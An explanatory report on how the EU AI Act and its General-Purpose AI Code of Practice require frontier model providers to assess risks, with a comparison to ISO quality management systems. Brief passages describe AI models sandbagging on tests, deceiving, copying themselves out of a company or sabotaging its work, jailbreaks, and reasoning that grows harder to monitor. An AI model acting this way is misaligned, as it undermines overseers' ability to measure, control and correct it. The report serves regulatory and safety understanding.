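# Risk management and quality management systems for general-purpose AI providers

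## Which duties fall on general-purpose AI providers

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Until recently, the companies that develop such models decided for themselves how to look for dangers in them and how much to do about what they found. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea have since passed laws that require at least the largest developers to look for and address these dangers in an organised way.

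A risk management system is a repeated process of identifying, analysing, judging and reducing risks over a product's life. A quality management system is the set of policies, roles, procedures and records an organisation uses to make sure its products meet requirements. Makers of medical devices run both. Whether a developer of general-purpose AI must run either depends first on the wording of the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

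### Models, systems and providers

The Act has separate rules for models and for systems. An AI system takes inputs and infers from them how to produce outputs such as predictions, text or decisions. A model is the trained core of such a system. For example, ChatGPT is a system that combines the GPT model that writes its answers with a chat window, filters and user accounts. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) reproduces the Act's definitions with the recent changes marked. Under these definitions, a model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", can competently do many distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before release.

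"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, included a numerical threshold in its guidelines. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines' criteria are that a model can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and that its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations. A floating point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that can have fractional parts. The total number of these operations in training is a rough measure of the effort that went into a model. The guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement, according to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

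A provider is the person or body that develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies whether or not the provider charges for it, and wherever the provider is based. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before releasing a model there. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the AI Act, it must stop representing the provider and tell the authorities why.

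A company can also become a provider by changing someone else's model, though most changes are too small to count. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the guidelines set an indicative threshold for such changes at a third of the computation used to train the original model. A firm that adapts a frontier model to legal work with a few thousand examples stays far below that.

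### Risk and systemic risk

The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. It does not specify how to combine the two, so whoever applies the definition has to decide. For example, a one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths both come to ten deaths on average, yet many people would judge the rarer, larger disaster worse.

The narrower term "systemic risk" covers only risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risks must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the products built on a model. That impact may come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

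Comparing a new model with the most advanced ones takes time and involves judgement. Article 51 therefore adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Ten thousand chips, each running at a full speed of 10^15 operations a second, would take about 12 days to reach that total.

The compute threshold is attractive because a provider can apply it before running any safety tests. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it, which can happen during training. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission may also designate a model that used less computation as posing systemic risk. A provider can ask for a designation to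 be reassessed after six months if it has new reasons.

Training computation is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold would eventually miss some dangerous models. It would also cover unremarkable ones as the most advanced models improve. Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold, which is still 10^25 operations, when changes in algorithms or hardware make it obsolete.

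### Two tracks of duties

The Act's explicit requirements for management systems are in its rules on high-risk AI systems. These systems are either used for purposes the Act lists as sensitive or serve as safety parts of regulated products. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples. Providers of high-risk systems must have a risk management system under Article 9 and a quality management system under Article 17. Smaller firms may use a simpler form of the quality management system.

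Providers of general-purpose models come under a different chapter. Article 53 applies to all of them and is mostly about documents. A provider must

- keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, ready for the authorities;
- give the companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
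- publish a summary of the content that it used for training.

A provider does not have to keep technical documentation or give information to those who build on its model if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights (the numbers learned in training) and information on the model's architecture and use. This exemption does not cover models that carry systemic risk.

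For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks to find weaknesses. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattacks. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property, or the environment; grave disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

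A company that only develops general-purpose models has no duty under Article 17 of the Act to run a quality management system, however powerful its models are. Article 9, on risk management, does not apply to it either. The Act states the duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks in a few lines, without listing steps, roles or records.

Recital 114 comes closest to a fuller description. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before a law's articles that explain its purposes; courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties on their own. Recital 114 refers to continuously assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and gives risk-management policies, including accountability and governance processes, as an example of how to do this. Article 56 also comes close, since it calls for codes of practice to cover the measures and procedures for managing systemic risk and how to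 document them. However, that instruction is for the officials who oversee the drafting of the codes.

A model provider that has to keep documentation current, test each model against the state of the art, report incidents promptly and secure its servers will need staff, procedures and records to do so. The Act leaves their form open. It is also not entirely clear when the work must begin, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before release, while Article 55 includes risks that stem from a model's development.

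### When one company is on both tracks

A company might train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and also sell a program for sorting job applications that is built on that model. As the model's provider, it would have the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and because recruitment is one of the listed uses, it would also need the systems that Articles 9 and 17 require for the program. The same engineers may do much of the work for both, but they would check the program for unfair treatment of some applicants and the model for risks such as helping someone carry out a large cyberattack. Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office supervises both, because it now has sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model.

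If the company instead sells only access to the model and a recruitment-software firm builds the program, the software firm is the provider of the high-risk system. It must comply with Articles 9 and 17, and a national authority supervises it. The model company must give it information under Article 53. Under the amended Article 25, the two must also agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the software firm needs to comply.

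If a customer turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool, Article 25 makes the customer the provider of that tool. The company behind the chatbot must cooperate by handing over technical documentation and explaining known failures, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. Companies therefore have a reason to write such a ban into their terms of use. A company that does so, and sells no hiring, credit-scoring or medical products of its own, may never have to set up the quality management system required by Article 17.

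### When the duties apply

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers under Articles 53 and 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

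Providers had legal duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not begin to investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* (EUbusiness) notes that older models have longer to comply but are not exempt.

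The amending regulation postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for listed uses had been due in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products in August 2027. As a result, the Commission can start enforcing the duties on model providers sixteen months before any of the high-risk duties apply. Only the high-risk duties prescribe a management system, so model providers cannot yet look to settled practice under Article 17 for guidance on their own duties.

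The rules are more lenient for systems already in use than for models. For example, a hiring program that a company lawfully put on the market before 2 December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until the company significantly changes the program's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

### What a code of practice adds

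Article 55 gives little detail, so most of the practical guidance for model providers comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover the duties in Article 53, and its third chapter, on safety and security, covers those in Article 55 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

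Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, while the Code binds only those that sign it. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have judged the Code adequate, so a signatory can use it as evidence that it meets the Act. A company that declines to sign has the same duties under the Act and must demonstrate by "alternative adequate means" that it fulfils them. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the safety chapter, so it must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way.

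The Code also gives providers less legal protection than a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. A company that follows a harmonised standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it complies with the duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Codes of practice confer no such presumption and have, in the words of the amending regulation, "limited legal effect". According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up Article 56, the Commission has also lost its power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. A provider that follows the Code fully therefore has good evidence of compliance but could still be found in breach.

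In practice the Code probably matters more than this suggests, even for companies that have not signed it. Those companies are expected to send the European Commission a report on how they intend to comply. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, infers from these requests that the office expects a provider either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters by other means.

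The Act specifies what model providers must achieve but little about how they should organise themselves to achieve it. Some people think each model needs its own cycle of risk assessment, as in the Code. Others want the whole organisation to run a quality management system in the tradition of ISO (the International Organization for Standardization). A third view is that society should first set numerical limits on tolerable risk, and a fourth is that companies should write, publish and follow their own frameworks. Supporters of these views disagree about who inside a company must be accountable for the risks, whether risk management can keep pace with the models, and whether certificates, audits and official checks show that it works.

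## The view that each model needs its own risk assessment cycle

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* treats each model with systemic risk as a separate case. Before releasing one in the EU, a company must work out what harm it could do, judge how likely and how severe that harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company may not release the model. The chapter has ten commitments, and the first seven lead up to a model's release. Samwald, Bengio and seven other experts led the drafting.

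### Why the process centres on the model

The argument starts from the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Suppose a company has two models, built by the same staff under the same procedures, but only one can find unknown security flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them. Good procedures help with both models, but the company has to test them to find out which could help someone attack a hospital. The tests change little unless someone must act on the results.

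In a statement published with the chapter, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs call the link to the most advanced capabilities the core of the Act's definition. They drafted the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to deal with it. They were already worried that the threshold of 10^25 operations would soon cover hundreds of models, and they urged the Commission to raise it, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, or consider capabilities as well as computation. An elaborate assessment of every model is easy to defend when it applies to a handful at the frontier, but harder to defend when it applies to hundreds that resemble models already on sale.

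The Commission's own case for the Code is more practical. In its FAQ, it promises to focus enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. Companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission also promised to be patient with signatories that needed time to implement every measure.

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, adds two points in favour. A company is unlikely to train a separate model for Europe because training one of this size costs so much, so an assessment made for the EU may in effect cover the model everywhere. When the Code appeared, it also went far beyond what companies were doing. Almost none had defined how much risk they would accept, which left them free to decide this at release, when commercial pressure is greatest.

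### The safety framework

A company first adopts a safety framework, its own document on how it assesses and limits severe risks. One framework covers all of the company's models, so part of the process does sit at company level. It must contain

- the points in a model's development at which the company will run quick tests, and the reasons for choosing them;
- the criteria for acceptable risk, including risk tiers, with a justification;
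- the safeguards that the company would need at each tier;
- a forecast of when the company will have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached so far;
- whether governments or other outsiders have a say in decisions to proceed, and how;
- who is responsible for managing the risks, and how the company will update the document.

The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company must state its assumptions. The forecast is needed because some safeguards, such as better protection against theft, take many months to build, and a company that waits for a test result before starting will not have them in time.

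The quick tests can be automatic. A company might run them each time the computation used for training doubles, or whenever it gives a new group of staff access. They are meant to catch surprises early and can trigger a deeper assessment. The company must do the full assessment at least once, before release, but may reuse earlier work that still fits the model.

### Identifying the risks

The full assessment begins with a list of risks. Four of them are on every company's list, because Samwald and colleagues specify them in an appendix:

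- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.** The model could make it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or make an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for instance by finding flaws in software automatically.
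- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could enable someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through deception or personalised persuasion.

The company must then look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples in the appendix include major accidents, loss of privacy, damage to democratic processes, harm to animal welfare and the concentration of power. For each potential risk, the company examines possible sources, including what the model can do, what it tends to do (its "propensities", such as a tendency to deceive) and what its setting allows it to do (its "affordances", such as access to tools or physical machinery).

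A candidate risk stays on the list only if it meets the Act's definition of a systemic risk. The definition requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, which excludes many candidates. A chatbot that gives biased advice about job applicants can do real harm, but weaker models may do the same, so a company could conclude that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities and drop it. Companies cannot drop the four specified risks this way. In practice, the treatment of many risks to fundamental rights depends on how each company interprets the definition.

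The company writes scenarios of how each remaining risk might come about. For example, if a company's new model is unusually good at programming, one scenario might involve a criminal gang with little technical skill. The gang uses the model to find an unknown flaw in software that hundreds of hospitals share and to write an attack, then demands a ransom from all the hospitals at once.

### Analysing and estimating the risks

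The company next gathers information that does not require testing the model. For the hospital scenario, this would include records of past attacks, the abilities of competing models, and the opinions of security specialists. The Code also lists forecasts, checks of training data for signs of tampering, and surveys of ordinary people who might be harmed.

The provider then tests the model. It might have the model try to break into practice networks with known weaknesses, or hire specialists to try to get the model to help with an attack (red-teaming). It might also run an uplift study, which compares how far people get at a task with and without the model. The tests must include some open-ended exploration, because a fixed set of questions can reveal only the abilities its designers thought of.

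A model may score low on a test of an ability it has because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little computing time, or because it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). The Code therefore requires state-of-the-art efforts to draw out a model's full abilities. Testers must at least match the skill of the attackers in the scenario and give the model the kinds of tools it will have in real products. They must also have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, a version with the fewest safeguards, since a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is.

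As in laboratory science, test results must be accurate within the test, carry over to conditions outside it, and be reproducible. The test team needs relevant expertise, and the Code's suggested qualifications are a doctorate, a published test method or three years' work in the field. For most risks and methods, the Code lists at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for testing. In most cases, outside evaluators must also test the model.

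Test results cover only part of a scenario. The gang also has to gain access to the model, get past its refusals, reach the hospitals' networks and avoid detection. Risk modelling means tracing this path from beginning to end and asking what makes each step easier or harder. A model that is excellent at finding flaws might add little to the danger if hospitals could repair the software within hours, while a mediocre one might add a lot if criminals already know the flaws and lack only the skill to exploit them.

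From all this, the company estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It must use state-of-the-art methods, but it can express the estimate in almost any form, such as "moderate", "unlikely, with high impact", or a range of percentages with a range of damages in euros. This flexibility is understandable where the evidence is thin, but it makes estimates difficult to compare, since one company's "moderate" may be another's "high".

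### Tiers, safety margin and the decision

The company uses the risk tiers in its framework, rather than the estimates alone, to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, but may also include its propensities or estimates of risk. For each risk, at least one tier must be above the level the model has reached, so that the company always has a next tier to watch for. The company may use other criteria only where tiers do not suit the risk, and never for the four specified risks.

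Reaching a tier makes the safeguards for that tier necessary, but does not in itself prevent a release. The company has to explain how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this keeps both acceptable.

A provider must also leave a safety margin to allow for three uncertainties. The danger may grow after the assessment, for example because someone gives the model better tools. The assessment may have underestimated the model. And the safeguards may fail or prove easy to get around. Suppose the invented company has set a tier at the point where a model completes half of its simulated break-ins without human help, but treats the tier as reached at 35%. If a model scores 40%, the company needs the stronger safeguards even though the score is below the tier's 50% threshold. The Code prescribes neither number and requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and take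 account of these uncertainties.

If the risks are acceptable, the company may proceed. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon will not be, it must first take measures to make and keep them acceptable. It may have to hold the model back, limit who can use it, or withdraw it if it is already on sale. It adds safeguards and then repeats the identification, analysis and decision. The rule covers further development and use as well as release, so a company cannot avoid it by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff.

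### Safety and security safeguards

The Code separates safeguards against what the model does, which it calls safety mitigations, from safeguards against people stealing it. For safety mitigations, a company might remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or open it first to a small group of vetted users. Which of these are enough depends on how the company releases the model. An output filter on the company's servers gives little protection once anyone can download the weights and run the model without it. The safeguards must also withstand deliberate attacks, such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

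The company names the attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include disgruntled or bribed insiders, AI models that might copy themselves outside the company or sabotage its work, and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The Code describes this last group as about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no existing access to the company. The company must defend against a foreign intelligence service only if it expects such an attack, given its models' current and expected capabilities.

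An appendix lists the measures, which include keeping a register of every device that stores the model's weights, encrypting the weights, checking the background of staff who can reach them, and reviewing who has access at least every six months. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same goal. A model is exempt if a better one is already free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

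### The Model Report

The company collects the results in a Model Report, where it justifies its decision to the AI Office. The Code requires a "detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin. The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This second requirement is one of the better ideas in the Code. If a company writes that its justification depends on no one having found a reliable way past the model's refusals, it can hardly argue that nothing relevant has changed once someone publishes one.

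Much of the rest of the report is evidence. It describes how the company built the model, how it expects people to use it, and which principles the model is meant to follow, including the company's standing instructions to it. It includes all test results relevant to the systemic risks and explains how testers scored them. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can interpret the scores itself. It compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. It explains the limits of the safeguards and attaches any reports by outside evaluators.

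Finally, the company describes in the report how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and notes anything that changes the wider risks, such as a new training technique or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. The AI Office sees the whole report, except for passages that national security law requires the company to remove.

### One release on the calendar

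Suppose the invented company has never made a model with systemic risk. Its training run passes 10^25 operations on 1 March 2027, and the company plans to release the model on 1 June.

| Date in 2027 | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Training crosses the compute threshold |
| 15 March | The company has notified the Commission |
| 12 April | The company has confirmed its safety framework |
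| 19 April | The AI Office has access to the full framework |
| 1 June | The company has completed the full assessment and releases the model; the Model Report is due |
| 22 June | The full Model Report is due if the company gave an interim report on 1 June |

The company has two weeks to notify the Commission, and then four weeks to confirm the framework by getting the approvals its own rules require. The framework must also be final two weeks before release, which would be 18 May, but the four-week deadline, in April, comes first. If the company had planned to release on 20 April, the two-week rule would have made the framework due on 6 April. The company must give the AI Office access to the framework within five business days of confirming it.

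These are the latest possible dates, since the two weeks can start as soon as a company learns that it will cross the threshold. If this company learned this on 1 February, its notification was due on 15 February and its framework on 15 March.

The assessment also needs to start early. If the main tests take 20 business days, they must begin by about 4 May, and any safeguards the company adds in response will need testing too. A company that leaves the tests until late May is in effect assuming that they will find no problems.

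The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The company can take up to 15 business days longer, to 22 June, if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In that case, it must hand over an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any changes to the wider risk picture. The extension applies only to the report, so the company still has to finish the assessment before 1 June. But the test results behind its reasons may reach the AI Office three weeks after the public starts using the model. Even without the extension, officials have no set time to study the report before release, and the company does not need their approval.

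### How much the companies decide for themselves

The obvious objection is that the companies choose the criteria by which they judge themselves. CSET raises it and answers that companies must define their tiers beforehand, so they cannot relax them when a release is near. This answer is weaker than it looks, because a company may update its framework. If the invented company's model crossed a tier in May, the company could redefine the tier and still release in June. It would have to record how and why the framework changed, justify the new criteria and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The Code therefore lets a regulator see the change, which is useful, but it does not set a fixed limit.

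A related complaint is about the word "appropriate", which appears throughout the chapter. The glossary defines it as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer. Best practice means what the providers themselves accept as best, which would be circular if it were the only standard. However, the glossary places the state of the art beyond best practice, and the opening recitals add that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art unless a company can conclusively rule out the risk with less.

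The Code requires tests, risk modelling and estimates to be at least state of the art, while the risk tiers, safety margin and safeguards need only be appropriate. It is therefore much stricter about how a company measures risk than about how much risk it may accept. Better science will not settle how much risk is acceptable, because two companies could agree on the chance of a disaster and still disagree on whether to take it.

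Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, looks for such judgements in the published safety report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This choice is cautious because it risks overrating the model's abilities rather than underrating them. Martino Lena objects that the report presents it as a technical detail, and that the Code lets each company decide how fully to justify such choices. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which companies make them, so that every company would have to explain its choice at each one.

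Her example is less damaging to the Code than she suggests. The Code warns that refusals can make a model look less capable than it is, and the Model Report must explain how testers scored each relevant test. The AI Office should therefore learn of the choice even if the public does not. Her other example from the same document is harder to answer. OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its underlying alignment, that is, on its having the aims its developers intended. A Model Report must mention such a change, but the Code does not specify how much loss of monitoring is acceptable.

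*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, finds the same problem in one of the four specified risks. It concludes that the current requirements leave companies "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and report biological risks. Companies use different methods, points of comparison and formats, so their results are hard to compare. Most evaluations also focus on the ordinary public version of a model. They cover less consistently the programmes that give trusted users a different form of access, which can change the risk considerably.

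Companies keep this discretion even when they must give written reasons, but a company that accepts a high risk has to put its argument on file, together with the evidence and the conditions under which the argument fails. That makes a bad decision easier to challenge, provided that someone reads the file. The public mostly cannot read it, because companies publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET also criticises this limit.

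### Lighter treatment for familiar models

Some models face lighter requirements because they resemble one that the company has reason to consider safe. The Code calls them "similarly safe or safer" models. A company makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify when the risk is manipulation but not when it is cyber offence.

The new model must meet three conditions. First, the company foresees no materially different scenario of harm. Second, the model scores no higher than the older one on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that do not materially increase the risk. Third, the company knows of no other difference, such as in design or safeguards, that would make the new model materially more dangerous.

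The concession is narrow, because the company must still carry out an assessment and write a Model Report. It does not need outside evaluators for that risk, and if the model qualifies for every risk, the company does not need to publish a summary. Without a rule like this, a company would have to arrange outside tests for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that people have used for a year without trouble.

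The weak point is the older model. It counts as a safe reference if the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, and if the model either has been through the full process or was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. A model from early 2025 may therefore qualify without ever having had the kind of assessment the Code describes. A company that compares each model with its immediate predecessor can also disregard a small gain every time. The appendix does not clearly prevent these gains from adding up, although it does require a wide margin for errors in the comparison. If the older model loses its status as safe, the company has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped.

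### What the regulator can do about it

The remaining reply to the critics is that the AI Office can find a signatory's criteria inadequate even if the signatory followed them. It can also demand documents. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

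How well it can use these powers depends partly on its staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. A year earlier, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. A Model Report on one frontier model may contain dozens of test results, and the same officials also have to follow up incidents and deal with companies that have not signed the Code.

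*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, the issue Martino Lena raises. In the same month, several civil society groups and researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties still rest on companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify test results itself. Until it does, the argument from regulatory access rests on what could happen.

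### Who has signed

The European Commission currently lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code. They include OpenAI, Google and other large developers, as well as IBM and smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Black Forest Labs. The list has shrunk since Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatures. Accexible, which was first on an earlier version, is no longer listed. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but the Commission does not explain the changes.

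The total number of signatories is a poor measure of support for the safety chapter, because its authors expected it to apply to at most 15 companies, and companies it doesn't apply to can sign the Code too. Which frontier developers signed matters more, and most of the large American ones did. In July 2026, just before enforcement began, OpenAI went a little further by publicly explaining how its safety and security work aligns with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

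Meta is the main American company that declined to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second objection has some merit. Article 55 does not mention risk tiers or forecasts, or explicitly require a company to hold back a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. But the Code is only one way to comply with the Act, and a company can propose another.

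xAI drew the line elsewhere. It announced in the same month that it supported AI safety and would sign the safety chapter, but it called the copyright rules overreach and said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation. Its objection was therefore not to the assessment of each model. The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing from the list.

The Code is still relevant to companies that stay out of it, because the Commission suggests that they justify their own measures with a gap analysis, which compares those measures with the Code's one by one.

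## The view that the organisation needs an ISO-style quality management system

The Code focuses mostly on the individual model, while quality management focuses on the company that makes the product and the ordinary ways it can fail. For example, nobody runs a test, someone follows last year's instructions, or a supplier changes a dataset without telling anyone. ISO and other standards bodies have spent decades writing rules to prevent such failures, and their European counterparts have now written a set for AI.

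### The case for looking at the whole company

*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, CEN and CENELEC's announcement of their new AI standard, lists governance, control over a product's life cycle, documentation and consistency among the benefits. It adds that such standards create legal certainty and turn law into practices engineers can use. The announcement contains no data to support these claims, and it comes from the two European bodies that produced the standard.

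A model assessment rarely covers the routines it depends on. The testers must have the right version of the model, whoever approves the release must see the latest results, and someone must notice if a test never took place. A large developer repeats such steps many times a year. If staff perform each of 200 steps correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of completing all 200 without a mistake is only about 13%. Taking more care over one model will not improve those odds much. The company needs procedures that make errors rarer, records that make them visible and a way to stop them from recurring.

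The Code requires signatories to check, at least once a year after release, whether they have kept to their own safety frameworks, and to plan how to correct any departures. But it has no general procedure for handling faults and little on suppliers, both of which are central to quality management.

### Plan, do, check, act

ISO's management standards share a four-step cycle that the American statisticians Walter Shewhart and W. Edwards Deming made popular. A company first plans, by setting objectives and deciding who will do what to reach them. It then does the work, checks the results against the plan, and acts on what it finds, which often means changing the plan for the next round. A model developer might plan to test every model for hacking ability each time the computation used for training doubles. It would then check by comparing the test records with the training records and looking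 for gaps.

Acting on a gap involves both correction, which repairs the case at hand, and corrective action, which removes the cause so that the fault does not come back. The procedure for both in EN 18286, the new European standard, is nearly the same as in ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems.

Take the invented company that released its model on 1 June 2027. On 6 July an employee preparing for an audit finds no result for a hacking test that the company's own procedure required on 20 April. The fault then goes through these steps:

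1. The company runs the missing test on a saved copy of the model from April.
2. It deals with the consequences. The saved copy had already reached a risk tier that the company noticed only in its full assessment at the end of May. For about six weeks, the company had therefore protected the weights less well than it should have. Security staff search the access logs for signs of theft.
3. It finds out how far the fault extends. The records of its other models show two more missing tests.
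4. It looks for the cause. An engineer started these tests by hand, from a reminder in her own calendar, and all three gaps fall in weeks when she was on leave.
5. It removes the cause by changing the training software, which now pauses at each doubling until a test result exists.
6. It checks that the remedy works. In September an auditor deliberately withholds a result to see whether training stops.
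7. It changes the written procedure and keeps a record of the fault, the remedy and the outcome.

An assessor who looked only at this model would probably have asked for the missing test and nothing else. The organisation would have kept using the calendar reminder, and the other models' records would still have had gaps.

However, corrective action begins only when someone finds that the company has not met a requirement. If the company had never thought of testing for hacking, no result would have been missing and every record would have been in order. This is a serious limit for a technology whose developers sometimes discover a model's abilities only after they have built it.

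### How certification works

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, and in most countries a national accreditation body checks that certification bodies are competent. The certification body's auditors first read the company's documents to see whether it is ready. They then return to interview staff and examine a sample of records, to check whether people do what the documents describe. The company must fix any serious failures before it receives the certificate, which normally lasts three years, and the auditors come back at least once a year during that time.

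Two features of this process matter for AI. First, the certificate covers only the scope written on it, which may be one department or product line. Second, the auditors examine the management system and do not repeat the product tests. In our example, they would check that a competent person ran the hacking test and that someone acted on the result, but they would not try to hack anything with the model themselves. A certificate is therefore evidence that the company works in an orderly way, but not that its products do less harm.

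### The ISO standards

ISO 9001 is the general standard for quality management and applies to any organisation. In the ISO 9000 family, quality means how well a product meets the requirements of customers and other interested parties. ISO 9001 therefore requires more than consistent production, since a company must also meet legal requirements and its customers' needs. The standard gives the company a disciplined way to meet those requirements, but it does not define what makes a particular product good. That definition has to come from outside the standard.

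ISO 31000, which covers risk in general, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. It describes how to set the context, then identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks, with monitoring and consultation throughout. ISO/IEC 23894, published jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission, applies this approach to AI. Both documents give guidance rather than requirements, so an auditor could not certify a company against either.

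ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, does set requirements. A company that follows it must

- assess the risks of its AI work, including the possible consequences for the organisation, individuals and society;
- decide how to treat those risks and choose suitable controls, meaning specific safeguards or procedures;
- assess the impact of its AI systems on individuals, groups and society, including the impact of foreseeable misuse;
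- carry out internal audits at planned intervals, with auditors who are impartial;
- have top management review the whole system at planned intervals.

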